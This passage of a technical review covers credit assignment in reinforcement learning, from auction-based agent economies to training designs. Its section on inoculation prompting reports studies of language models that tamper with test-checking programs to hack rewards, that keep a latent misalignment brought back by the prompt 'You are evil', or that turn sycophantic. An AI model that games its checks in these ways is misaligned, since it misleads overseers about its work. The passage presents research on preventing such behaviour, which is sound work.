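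The Hayek machine proved hard to reproduce. Kwee and colleagues built a modified version and found that it was still difficult to keep stable. When they supplied five rules known to solve the puzzle, the system reached stacks of 30 blocks within 1,000 attempts. Progress slowed when they let these rules create new agents, probably because these agents always won their auctions and disrupted a working solution. When the system had to discover the rules itself, it typically stalled at five blocks.

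### Second prices and duplicate bidders

In the Hayek machine the winner pays its own bid, so an agent that expects to earn 7 does best by bidding just enough to win. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The winner's bid doesn't affect the price, so no bidder can gain by bidding more or less than it expects to earn. If the rule that earns 5 bids 8 and the rule that earns 7 bids 7, the first wins, pays 7 and loses 2. If the first bids 5 instead, the second wins, pays 5 and gains 2.

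In a chain of actions, the value of acting also includes what the next winner will pay for the resulting state, so it depends on other agents' bids. Chang and colleagues prove that honest bidding is still a Nash equilibrium, meaning no agent can gain if only it changes its bid, and that honest bids make the whole system act optimally.

However, a plain Vickrey auction creates money between steps. The previous winner receives the next winner's full bid, but the next winner pays only the second-highest bid. An agent can therefore bid an enormous amount at no cost to itself, which inflates the value of every state that leads to that auction. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble.

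A worse agent can also keep control indefinitely. Suppose two agents would earn 1 and 2 from having control, but the first bids 100 and the second bids 0. The winner must pay the other agent's bid, so the first wins and pays nothing. The second would have to pay 100 to take over, so neither has a reason to change its bid.

Chang and colleagues address both problems by giving every agent at least one duplicate that performs the same action. When all agents bid honestly, the two highest bids are equal, so the winner pays exactly what the previous winner receives. Duplicates also add competition, although they don't rule out the bad equilibrium if they bid independently. With one bid of 100 and three of 0, for example, no agent gains by changing its bid. But in one experiment, on classifying transformed images of digits, the duplicates shared a bidding network. If two such duplicates each bid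 100 for something worth 1, the winner would lose 99, and training would push both bids down.

In the simplest experiment, four actions earned 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and random exclusions gave every agent a chance to win. The system with duplicates produced bids closer to these values and a better overall policy than a first-price auction, a Vickrey auction without duplicates, or a version in which agents kept their rewards and paid nothing for control.

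Another experiment used a chain of six states, with a reward of 0.8 at the right-hand end. No system without duplicates found the best policy. When winners received the next agent's full bid but paid only the second-highest bid, a bubble formed even with duplicates, and the agent that moved left outbid the agent that moved right. The system learned fastest when each winner paid the second-highest bid and the previous winner received that same amount.

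These agents had no wealth to lose. Each learned to bid through PPO, a policy-gradient method, and its reward was its revenue minus the price it paid. The theorem shows that honest bidding is an equilibrium, but not that this training will reach it.

### Promises tested against results

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, use an auction to show how an agent with limited computing power can learn to act well. The agent faces a series of decisions. For each one, competing hypotheses recommend actions and promise rewards between 0 and 1, and the agent makes its own estimate of the reward it will get.

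Their definition of rationality has two requirements. In the long run, the agent's estimates must not exceed its rewards on average. And if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must test it by following its recommendations. The agent can keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the total shortfall in those tests (promised rewards minus actual rewards) grows without limit.

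An auction can meet both requirements. The hypothesis with the highest bid wins control, pays the reward it promised and receives the actual reward. It can't bid more than its wealth, so a hypothesis that keeps earning less than it promised loses the ability to win. Every hypothesis also receives small allowances, so even a bankrupt one eventually gets another chance. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, but the sum of each hypothesis's allowances grows without limit.

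In one example, the agent can take a known amount or bet on a binary digit of π that is too far out for it to compute in time. The bet pays 1 if the digit is 1 and 0 otherwise. One hypothesis promises the known amount and always delivers it. Others recommend the bet, promise slightly less than 0.5, and deliver more on average. The agent can't keep rejecting any of these hypotheses, so it learns to bet when the known amount is below 0.5 and to take the known amount when it is above 0.5.

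A hypothesis makes promises only about the action it recommends, so it can't block another action by rating it worthless, as a trader can with the futarchy hack. To suppress a rival, it has to promise more than the rival does and then pay for control.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if an agent can efficiently identify an option that guarantees some reward, the agent's long-run average reward will be at least that high. The same holds for the average value of options whose rewards are random, or only look random to an agent with limited computing power. A hypothesis therefore can't stay in control forever by overstating the reward its choices will bring.

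But the guarantee doesn't limit how long learning takes. In one allowance scheme that Oesterheld and colleagues suggest, hypothesis number i receives 1/(n·i²) in round n. Suppose the hypothesis in control promises 0.5 and delivers it, while another could deliver 0.9. The better hypothesis has to save more than 0.5 before it can win. This takes 4 rounds if it is second on the list, 51 if it is third, and about 3 × 10²¹ if it is tenth. Other schemes could shorten the wait.

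The theory is also myopic, since it considers only the reward for the current decision. A hypothesis could keep every promise it made and still gain influence by steering the agent into situations where only that hypothesis gives good advice. This wouldn't violate the guarantee, which compares the agent's rewards only with the options in the decisions it actually faces.

### One purse for bets, actions and votes

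In a broader model that he calls messy, the AI researcher Richard Ngo sketches a rational agent whose internal traders bet on beliefs, bid for actions and vote on values. The traders earn money by predicting observations correctly, and by taking actions that lead to reward or raise the agent's expected future value. They spend it on control of the agent's actions for a number of time steps, votes about what to reward, and computation. Traders that do similar computations can merge to save money.

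Separating the markets doesn't stop a trader from profiting in one by acting in another, because the traders use the same money in all three. Suppose the rule that overbids by 3 also buys ten bets at 0.2 each, and each bet pays 1 if a certain observation occurs. If the rule then uses its control to bring about that observation, it loses 3 in the auction but gains 8 on the bets, for a net gain of 5. Commenters on Ngo's proposal raised this problem, and one suggested that a trader's best strategy would be to create as much chaos as possible that only it could predict.

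As in the earlier betting market, the profit would disappear if other traders could predict what the winner would do, but this kind of chaos would prevent that. Keeping separate money for each market would stop traders from using betting profits to buy control, but it would also remove a central feature of the model, which is that traders that predict or act well gain more influence over the agent's values.

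A rich trader could keep its position by voting to reward something it finds easy. Ngo replies that other traders would then bid more for the right to act, so the rich trader would have to reward something that only it could achieve. Votes could also have diminishing returns, so that spending a hundred times as much would give less than a hundred times the influence. A commenter doubts that a trader with most of the money would find it hard to keep its position, and thinks the agent would need random exploration or gifts of money to other traders. Ngo accepts that such takeovers can happen, and compares them to people joining a cult and then looking for evidence that it is right.

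### Markets with many goods

Baum's property rights keep bystanders from sharing a reward, but they also allow only one agent to act at a time and require every bidder to value the whole world. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, propose a "wide market" that divides the state into many goods. Each agent buys only the goods it needs, transforms them and sells the results. Many agents can then act at once, as in Holland's system, but each has a clear claim to what it produces.

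An agent that turns one unit of input into three units of output, each selling for 2, can offer up to 6 for the input. Repeating this calculation backwards through the market amounts to backpropagation, the method that calculates how each weight in a neural network affects the network's error. *The Credit Assignment Problem* likewise describes backpropagation as the correct version of what the bucket brigade was meant to do.

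The proposal is theoretical and leaves two problems open. Finding prices at which all the trades balance is often intractable, and it is unclear how to assign property when agents observe only part of the state. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also assume that an agent's actions change only the goods it owns. An agent whose action damaged other agents' goods would not pay for the harm.

### Where payment fails

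An overbidding component loses wealth only after it wins control, so the more wealth it has, the longer it can keep winning. In the opening example, the overbidding rule lost control after five auctions because it had only 20 to spend. If early luck had left it with 20,000, it could have kept control for 6,665 auctions, and its action would have earned 2 less than the better rule's action in each one.

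Wealth limits what an agent can bid, but an agent that can already afford its bid gains no control from having more. In a small maze task, Kwee and colleagues found that all the agents' bids converged to the reward of 100, while the wealth of those that solved the task ranged from about 100 to 950. In a prediction market, by contrast, every increase in a trader's wealth gives it more influence over the price.

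Agents can also collude. Suppose two agents each bid 8 for the states that the other produces. Each pays 8 and receives 8, and a useful rival that bids 6 never gets to act. Conserving money doesn't prevent this, because the same money goes back and forth. One agent will lose 8 when the episode ends, but in a long episode the pair could keep control for many steps first. An owner in the Hayek machine can also keep the world by outbidding everyone, since it pays only itself. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest discouraging this by charging owners a small rent at every step, which would also gradually drain the colluding pair's money.

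Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, tested whether one agent could monopolise an auction among language-model agents. Each agent was a set of prompts for the same model, with a fixed bid. The system replaced bankrupt agents and made modified copies of rich ones. For a set of financial research questions, Qi and colleagues added a generalist with all four tools to a group of specialists with one tool each. The generalist multiplied briefly but soon fell back to a single agent, while two kinds of specialist grew to between five and eight agents each. This is evidence that a generalist does not automatically gain a monopoly, but it comes from a small economy. The societies tested had 10 to 17 agents, according to the Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds*.

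The auction also contributed less than the turnover of agents. Removing it lowered average accuracy on the financial questions from 52.5% to 48%. Accuracy fell to 33.5% without copies of successful agents, and to 26% without new agents to replace failed ones. On a standard set of mathematics problems, the best run reached 57%, but runs averaged 43.9%, below the 51.9% scored by a single unrestricted agent using the same model.

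In ordinary neural-network training, components don't bid what they expect to earn, and they have no separate wealth to lose if they earn less. Schmidhuber's "neural bucket brigade" of 1989 came closer, because it treated the network's weights as money that the learning process had to conserve.

The baseline in a policy gradient is the nearest thing to a price. If a rule that earns 5 and a rule that earns 7 had equal shares of control, the baseline would be 6, and training would weaken the rule that earns 5 and strengthen the other, much as the auction does. But if the better rule rarely had control, it couldn't take over by bidding more, as it could in the auction.

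## Training designs that separate credit from control

A policy gradient does not penalise control over actions, so a trainer who wants control to receive less credit has to change other parts of training. These include which actions are sampled, how much each sample counts, what an update compares the reward with, and which prompt the model is given when the reward arrives. Baselines and verified votes already partly reduce the credit for control in ordinary training, as auction prices, randomised decisions and zero-sum scores do in markets.

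### Keeping every alternative sampled

In on-policy training, the component that controls the actions also determines the training data. The most direct remedy is to draw training actions from a second policy that gives every action some minimum probability. An off-policy correction then divides each update by the probability that the second policy gave the action.

In the two-action bandit where the natural policy gradient, with a baseline of −1, had locked in the worse action, the better action was left with a probability of one in a million. If the trainer now makes 10% of the choices at random, each action comes up at least 5% of the time. The better action appears about once in twenty updates and moves the gap between the logits by 40α in its favour. The other nineteen updates move the gap back by about 20α in total, so the better action gains about α per update. The expected gain was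 the same before the random choices were added, but now it occurs in actual runs.

Chung and colleagues prove that this works in general for a bandit with one best action and bounded rewards, even if the rewards are random and the baseline is badly chosen. Let ε be the smallest probability that any action has at update t. The natural gradient converges to the best action, meaning the chance of a substantial shortfall goes to zero, if t·ε² grows without limit. This is because the best action's lead grows in proportion to t, while the accumulated noise grows roughly like √t/ε. A constant floor on the probabilities meets the condition, and so does one that falls like t^(−1/4), which is still 3% after a million updates. A floor that falls like t^(−1/2) falls too fast to meet it.

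A floor protects a fast update rule but doesn't speed up a slow one, because the correction leaves the average update unchanged. Under a plain policy gradient, a program habit with a share of one in a million would still need about 170 million updates to regain half the control, compared with about 4,600 under the natural gradient with a floor.

A floor on each action's probability makes the policy keep taking bad actions during training. With ten actions and a floor of 2% for each, a fifth of the choices are random. The correction also makes updates noisier while the policy is undecided, although Chung and colleagues find that it makes them much less noisy when the policy is nearly certain, which is when lock-in happens. Long tasks are harder because a floor of 5% at each of ten decisions guarantees any particular sequence of choices a probability of only about one in ten trillion.

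A floor also doesn't help when the policy's own answers set the reward. If five responses are sampled and those matching the majority answer are rewarded, a policy that is right 5% of the time and otherwise gives the same wrong answer will have a right response rewarded only 1.4% of the time. Training then keeps weakening the right answer even though it is sampled regularly.

In tasks with several steps, an early choice can also look bad because the policy hasn't yet learned what to do next. Suppose one opening move leads to a reward of 1 if the policy follows it up correctly, which it does 20% of the time, and another always earns 0.5. Training then favors the opening move that earns 0.5, and the policy gets less and less practice at the follow-up that would have made the other one better. *Structure Matters* (Klein, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trains the last decision first, freezes it,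 and then trains the decision before it, so the follow-up is already reliable when the policy learns the opening move.

With exact gradients, the number of updates this method needs grows at most as the fourth power of the task's effective length, apart from logarithmic factors. With plain policy gradients, the number grows exponentially or faster in some examples. But this method requires the trainer to be able to start the task from its later states and to store the policies for the decisions already trained.

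### Penalties on certainty and on change

A trainer can add an entropy bonus to the reward instead of changing the samples. The bonus is τ times the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability across actions. At the optimum, each action's probability is proportional to exp(reward / τ). In the arithmetic case, the program habit ends with 95% of the control if τ is 0.1 and 73% if τ is 0.3, regardless of its starting share.

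By contrast, a penalty for leaving the starting policy makes the final shares depend on the starting ones. If the program habit had started at 1% instead of 20%, it would reach only 17% with a penalty strength of 0.1. If it had started at 80%, it would reach 92% with a strength of 0.3. The penalty protects whatever habits the starting model already favoured, whether useful or harmful.

The two penalties also have different effects when components X and Y are equally good. An entropy bonus would move them to equal shares, provided that they take different actions, while a penalty for leaving the starting policy would keep them at their starting ratio of two to one. Both would prevent X's initial advantage from growing without limit.

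Both penalties prevent lock-in better than they cure it. With two actions, an entropy bonus replaces the difference in reward, d, by

d + τ ln((1 − w) / w)

where w is the better action's share. When the program habit has 1% of the control and τ is 0.1, this raises the effective difference from 0.3 to 0.76. But the update still multiplies the result by w(1 − w), so the habit grows only about two and a half times as fast as before.

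A policy trained with an entropy bonus never fully adopts the best action. At τ = 0.3, the policy still gives 27% of its answers in prose, and its average accuracy is 82%, compared with 90% for programs alone. Chung and colleagues make the same objection. In an image-classification test in *Delightful Policy Gradient* (Osband, 2026), small bonuses made almost no difference and large ones ruined accuracy.

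Penalties of this kind depend only on the probabilities of outputs. If two motivations lead to the same actions throughout training, control can shift from one to the other without changing any output, so the shift adds no penalty.

### Training more than once

Lock-in by chance affects only some runs, so a trainer can start several and keep the best. If each of k runs fails independently with probability q, all of them fail with probability q^k. At the 22% failure rate that Chung and colleagues saw with their largest steps, three runs would all fail about 1% of the time, five about 0.05%, and ten less than 0.0001%.

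Mei and colleagues prove this for the natural gradient. For at least one run to converge to the best action with probability 1 − δ, a trainer needs a number of runs proportional to log(1/δ), and the successful run still converges exponentially fast. Using several runs therefore avoids the trade-off between speed and certainty, because any one run can fail as long as another succeeds. The constant of proportionality depends on the problem. If each run has a 90% chance of failing, it takes 44 runs to reduce the chance that they all fail to 1%. The theorem assumes rewards without noise.

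The arithmetic assumes that the runs are independent, which may not be true when they start from the same model. If the best component is so rare that a mediocre one gets ahead even with exact gradients, every run will stall in the same place. If this happens on a tenth of tasks, no number of runs can bring the failure rate below 10%.

The trainer also has to choose which policy to keep. If two policies have success rates near one-half that differ by one percentage point, telling them apart takes roughly 20,000 graded answers from each. If the grade is itself a majority vote, the trainer may choose a run that has collapsed to answering 0. When runs have equal rewards but different habits, the reward gives no reason to prefer one over another.

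### More weight for rare successes

Control compounds partly because policy gradient methods learn slowly about actions the policy rarely takes. In a classification task where the only feedback is whether the policy's guess was right, the average update for an image equals the supervised update times the probability the policy gives the right label, so a right label with a probability of 1% gets a hundredth of the supervised update.

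Osband counteracts this with a quantity called delight, the product of an action's advantage and its surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of its probability. The method multiplies each update by

gate = 1 / (1 + e^(−delight))

For a common action, the gate is close to one-half. For an action with a probability of 1%, it is 0.91 if the advantage is +0.5 and 0.09 if the advantage is −0.5. Rare successes therefore count almost in full, while rare failures hardly count. Osband reasons that a rare success is a discovery, whereas the policy already avoids a rare failure.

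This changes the average direction of training as well as its noise. With no baseline, the factor p in the classification example becomes p/(1 + p). An image that the policy classifies correctly 99% of the time then has 50 times the weight of one it classifies correctly 1% of the time, instead of 99 times.

In Osband's test on handwritten digits, the method closed about half the gap between a policy gradient and supervised training. A plain policy gradient could not match it even with exact averages. When a small transformer had to reverse a sequence of tokens, the method's lead over PPO and REINFORCE grew with sequence length. In 28 simulated control tasks, with three runs each, it was never the worst method.

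The gain for a rare component is still modest. The gate can't exceed 1, so a rare success counts at most about twice as much as a common one, and an action the policy never samples gets no reinforcement.

Random rewards cause a more serious problem. Suppose prose has 99% of the control and is right 60% of the time, while a rival habit has the other 1% and is right 30% of the time. The rival's right answers have an advantage of about +0.4 and a gate of 0.86, and its wrong answers have an advantage of about −0.6 and a gate of 0.06. Its average advantage is −0.30, but gating raises it to +0.08, so the rival gains influence until it has about 8% of the control, although the policy would do better without it. A rare ending such as "Therefore", with no effect on the answer, would spread until half the answers used it.

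In these cases, an action gains reinforcement for being rare, regardless of its merit, which is the reverse of the original problem. Osband's bandit proofs and digit test don't reveal this effect, because in both the action fully determines the reward. The effect could matter when a language model earns one reward for a whole answer, because the same early choice can then lead to different rewards. Osband leaves open whether the method always converges and whether it works for training large language models.

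### Sampling with hints

If a model almost never solves a problem, weighting its successes differently will not help much. Trainers often respond by showing the model a hint or part of a solution, collecting the successful answers, and training on them as if the model had found them without help. Kim and Barke (2026) analyse how this affects credit in *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning*. If the hinted policy gives an answer probability q and the ordinary policy gives it π, training without a correction acts as if the reward were multiplied by q/π.

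In their example, two answers are right. The ordinary policy gives them probabilities of 1% and 4%, and the hinted policy gives them 10% and 2%. The hints raise the success rate from 5% to 12%, but they also turn two equal rewards of 1 into effective rewards of 10 and 0.5. An answer the hints favour gains credit because it is sampled more often, much as a trader in the internal market profits from picking the action while the update attributes that action to all the traders.

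The distortion can lead training to a worse solution. Kim and Barke simulated a hinted policy that favoured answers worth 0.5 over answers worth 1 by a factor of 4.3. The effective rewards became 2.15 and 0.46, and training levelled off at an actual reward of 0.5. Without the hints, the policy went on to find the answers worth 1.

Even hints that favour all successes equally magnify the reward but not the penalty for leaving the starting policy. If hints make successes eight times as common, the penalty has an eighth of its intended strength relative to the reward. In simulations of this effect, the objective measured on hinted samples kept rising, while the intended objective peaked after about 70 steps and then fell.

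Dividing by q/π removes the bias but adds noise. In another simulation, the ordinary policy initially produced the best answers 60% of the time, and the hinted policy 0.003% of the time. Only about one in 2,100 batches of 16 hinted samples contained one of those answers, and the correction then weighted it by about 20,000. More than 80% of corrected runs failed to reach a reward of 0.9. With batches of 256, 5.5% still failed, whereas every run without hints succeeded. The hinted policy lacked the floor that Chung and colleagues require.

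The correction multiplies one ratio per token, so it becomes unstable for long answers. An average ratio of 1.02 over 1,000 tokens gives a factor of about 400 million. Kim and Barke reduce the problem by generating many answers in parallel. Whenever the answers' weights become too unequal, they copy the partial answers with large weights and drop some of those with small ones. Under certain stability assumptions, extra length then adds to the variance rather than multiplying it.

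One experiment compared ordinary training with hint-based training, with and without this correction, on Qwen3-1.7B, using 500 hard problems that the model solved about 2% of the time. Ordinary training was ahead for roughly the first 250 of 500 updates, then fell behind. The resulting model was less likely than the untrained one to solve a problem at least once in many attempts. Its few early successes had come from a handful of problems, and training had narrowed its behaviour to those. Training with hints avoided this collapse with or without the correction. With the correction, the gain over ordinary training was statistically significant when the model had many attempts at each problem, but not when it had only one.

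Hints don't change existing bystander patterns and may add new ones. Kim and Barke show that training on hinted successes without a correction amounts to fine-tuning on the hinted policy's successful answers. Similarly, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner's model learned to hack from honest solutions because it had written those solutions under an instruction that was missing during training.

### What would have happened otherwise

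The designs so far change how often an action enters the update or how heavily it counts. Counterfactual methods change the comparison, by estimating whether the reward would have come if the policy had acted differently. Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, a 2023 paper, define an action's contribution to a rewarding outcome u as

c(a, u) = P(u | a) / P(u) − 1

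where both probabilities are from the point of decision onwards. By Bayes' rule this equals P(a | u) / π(a) − 1, which compares the probability of the action in hindsight with its probability beforehand. For a softmax policy, the change to the action's logit becomes

R · (P(a | u) − π(a))

This has the same form as the rule for components, R(r_i − w_i), except that the probability of the action given the reward replaces a component's responsibility for the action.

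A version of their test environment shows how an action can get no credit for a reward that follows it. At the start of a corridor, an agent picks up a key half the time. Further on, an apple that gives a reward of 1 falls half the time, whatever the agent did. At the end is a door, and only an agent with the key can reach the treasure behind it.

Suppose the agent skips the key and gets an apple. REINFORCE without a baseline raises the logit for skipping by 0.5 because a reward followed, even though the agent would have gotten the apple anyway. The agent skipped the key in half of the episodes with an apple, the same fraction as in all episodes, so P(a | u) − π(a) is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and an update weighted by this difference leaves the logit unchanged. When the agent finds the treasure, it must have picked up the key, so the same update raises the logit for picking it up by 0.5 times the treasure's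 value.

REINFORCE's mistakes about the apples cancel on average, but this can take many episodes. With 100 chances of an apple per episode, the total from apples has a standard deviation of 5. If the treasure is worth 1, it takes about 400 episodes for the benefit of the key to reach twice its standard error. In experiments with 100 steps between the key and the door, Meulemans and colleagues' method learned to collect the treasure in far fewer episodes than the alternatives. As the distance grew, its performance stayed fairly stable, while the other methods' performance fell.

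The agent has to learn the hindsight probabilities, and errors in them bias the update. Credit also depends on how outcomes are described. If the description records that the agent was holding the key when the apple fell, the hindsight probability that the agent picked up the key will be 1, and picking up the key will get credit for the apple. An earlier method that measured contributions to whole states had this flaw. Describing outcomes only by their rewards avoids it, but then an apple and a treasure of equal value have the same description.

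Testing one action at a time can also miss a real cause. If either of two actions would have been enough to earn a reward, changing one makes no difference, so each would get zero credit. In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) replay an episode with different subsets of its actions replaced, keeping the same random events wherever possible. An action's credit is the average effect of replacing it, taken over all the orders in which the actions could be replaced. Here, replacing either action first has no effect, and then replacing the other removes the whole reward, so each action gets half the credit.

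The main test of the new method separates skill from luck. The first of 100 actions selects a branch. On one branch the last action determines the reward, and on the other a coin flip does. The new method gave the last action no credit on the coin-flip branch. When the rewards were noisy, it succeeded more often than every other method tested, and both PPO and REINFORCE failed. Without noise, several older methods did as well or better.

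In a second test, an agent had to resist a tempting shortcut at every step of a chain. Every method started with one recording of a perfect run. The other methods had stopped working by the time the chain reached 15 steps, while the new method continued to learn on longer chains. However, the new method used 16 extra simulated episodes for each real one, so it had no advantage in total computation.

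The credit an action receives depends on which action replaces it. In a 13-step task where an agent fetches a key and unlocks a door, Li and colleagues found that credit was nearly uniform across steps when the replacements were random moves. When the replacements came from a policy that could already navigate, the steps after the door received almost no credit. During training, they draw replacements from the policy itself. A habit with 99% of the control then receives little credit for any single answer, because the replacement usually comes from the same habit.

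Neither method changes what training reinforces on average, provided the estimates are accurate. Li and colleagues prove that their credits have the same expected gradient as the original rewards. The methods remove accidental credit sooner, so a useless action is less likely to gain control by chance. But a component that helps in most situations can still take control in the few where it does harm. And since credit goes to actions, two components that favour the same action still share the credit for it, regardless of what each would do in other situations.

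### Changing the prompt under which the reward arrives

When a trainer knows that a reward reinforces bad behaviour, such as tampering with tests, but can't repair the reward, the trainer can still influence what the model learns from it. Inoculation prompting does this by adding an instruction during training that asks for or permits the bad behaviour, and removing the instruction afterwards. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in separate papers that share the main title *Inoculation Prompting*.

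The mixture model may partly explain this. If the model hacks 20% of the time and hacking earns 1 more reward than honest work, the average credit to hacking is 0.2 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.16. If an instruction raises the rate to 95%, the average credit falls to 0.95 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. The instruction already accounts for most of the hacking, so the update has less left to strengthen. This fits the finding by Wichers and colleagues that prompts that elicit a behaviour more strongly also protect better against it. The update may also tie the behaviour to the instruction, as *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes, so that the trigger lies outside the model's normal inputs.

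The effect can be large in reinforcement learning. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained two Qwen models on number puzzles with a checking program that they could tamper with, and included an instruction pointing out the loophole only during training. The models exploited it in nearly every training attempt, but almost never after the instruction was removed. A drawback is that attempts that exploit a loophole give the model little practice at the real task.

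Africa and Holmes (2026) are more cautious about such protection in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*. They cite one study in which the method was only partly effective against reward hacking, and another that attributes some of the method's benefit to training with a fixed prompt, whatever its content. They also report that Anthropic used the method in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training and as a backup for Claude Mythos Preview. How the model receives the permission seems to matter, since *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on synthetic documents did not protect models from the broader misalignment that reward hacking can cause.

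Inoculation leaves the behaviour in the model. Tan and colleagues trained a model on insecure code under a prompt that called the model malicious and evil. It behaved well with an ordinary prompt, but telling it "You are evil" brought the misalignment back. Prompts about writing code, even secure code, also did so to some degree. The method also needs a prompt that can produce the behaviour. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that their prompts often failed to do this, and they used a small trained set of extra weights instead.

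To make the trigger harder to reach, Africa and Holmes replaced the English instruction with a new token. They trained the token to stand for the unwanted trait, used it as the prompt during fine-tuning, and deleted it before deployment. They tested this on three open models of about 30 billion parameters. After training on reckless advice about extreme sports, one Qwen model gave misaligned answers 32% of the time when a user typed the English instruction. Using the token in training and then deleting it reduced this to 0.1%, and putting the token back restored the trait.

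The new token failed against sycophancy. With it, Qwen agreed with users' wrong answers 27% of the time, compared with 30% without inoculation and 18% with an English instruction. The token also failed against harassment. One of the three models lost part of a desired trait that the same examples were meant to teach. These tests used supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show how well the token would work when a policy chooses its own training actions.

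Africa and Holmes also compared the new token with gradient routing, which sends the updates from flagged examples into separate weights and then deletes those weights. This is the most literal way to keep credit from reaching the rest of the policy. Gradient routing let less of the bad behaviour through in 11 of 12 main comparisons, but it also removed good behaviour. In the sports test on Gemma, it preserved the desired trait in 13% of answers, compared with 89% for the new token.

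Recontextualisation changes the prompt between sampling and training. As Africa and Holmes describe it, the model writes its answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour and then trains on them under one that permits it. Suppose the model thinks about hacking in 5% of answers under the first prompt and 40% under the second. Training on answers from the first prompt lowers the rate under the second from 40% towards 5%. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner's earlier experiment sampled under the more permissive prompt and trained under the less permissive one, and hacking increased.

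Both methods require the trainer to know which behaviour to name in the prompt. If a motivation has produced only good actions so far, the trainer has no bad behaviour to name.

### Three failures and the designs that address them

The table relates these designs to three problems: the policy can commit to a worse component by chance, its own answers can determine its rewards, and training can credit patterns that accompany success without causing it.

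| Design | Chance commitment | Self-made reward | Bystander credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum sampling probability | Prevents it in bandits; weak in long tasks | No: a sampled minority answer still earns nothing | No |
| Entropy bonus | Reduces it, but keeps some bad actions | Slows the loss of minority answers | No |
| Penalty for leaving the starting policy | Reduces it if the starting shares are good | Limits the loss of minority answers | Limits the growth of new habits, preserves old ones |
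| Several runs | Yes, if failures are independent | Only if an outside check picks the run | No: equal rewards give no basis for choosing |
| Delight gate | Helps rare successes, if the policy samples them | No | Can make it worse when rewards are random |
| Sampling with hints | Can prevent it or steer training to a worse solution | Only if the hints add outside information | Can add patterns that came from the hint |
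| Counterfactual credit | Reduces accidental credit | No: it traces whatever reward it receives | Yes for actions without effect, no for components that favour the same action |
| Inoculation and recontextualisation | No | No | Partly, for behaviour the trainer can name |
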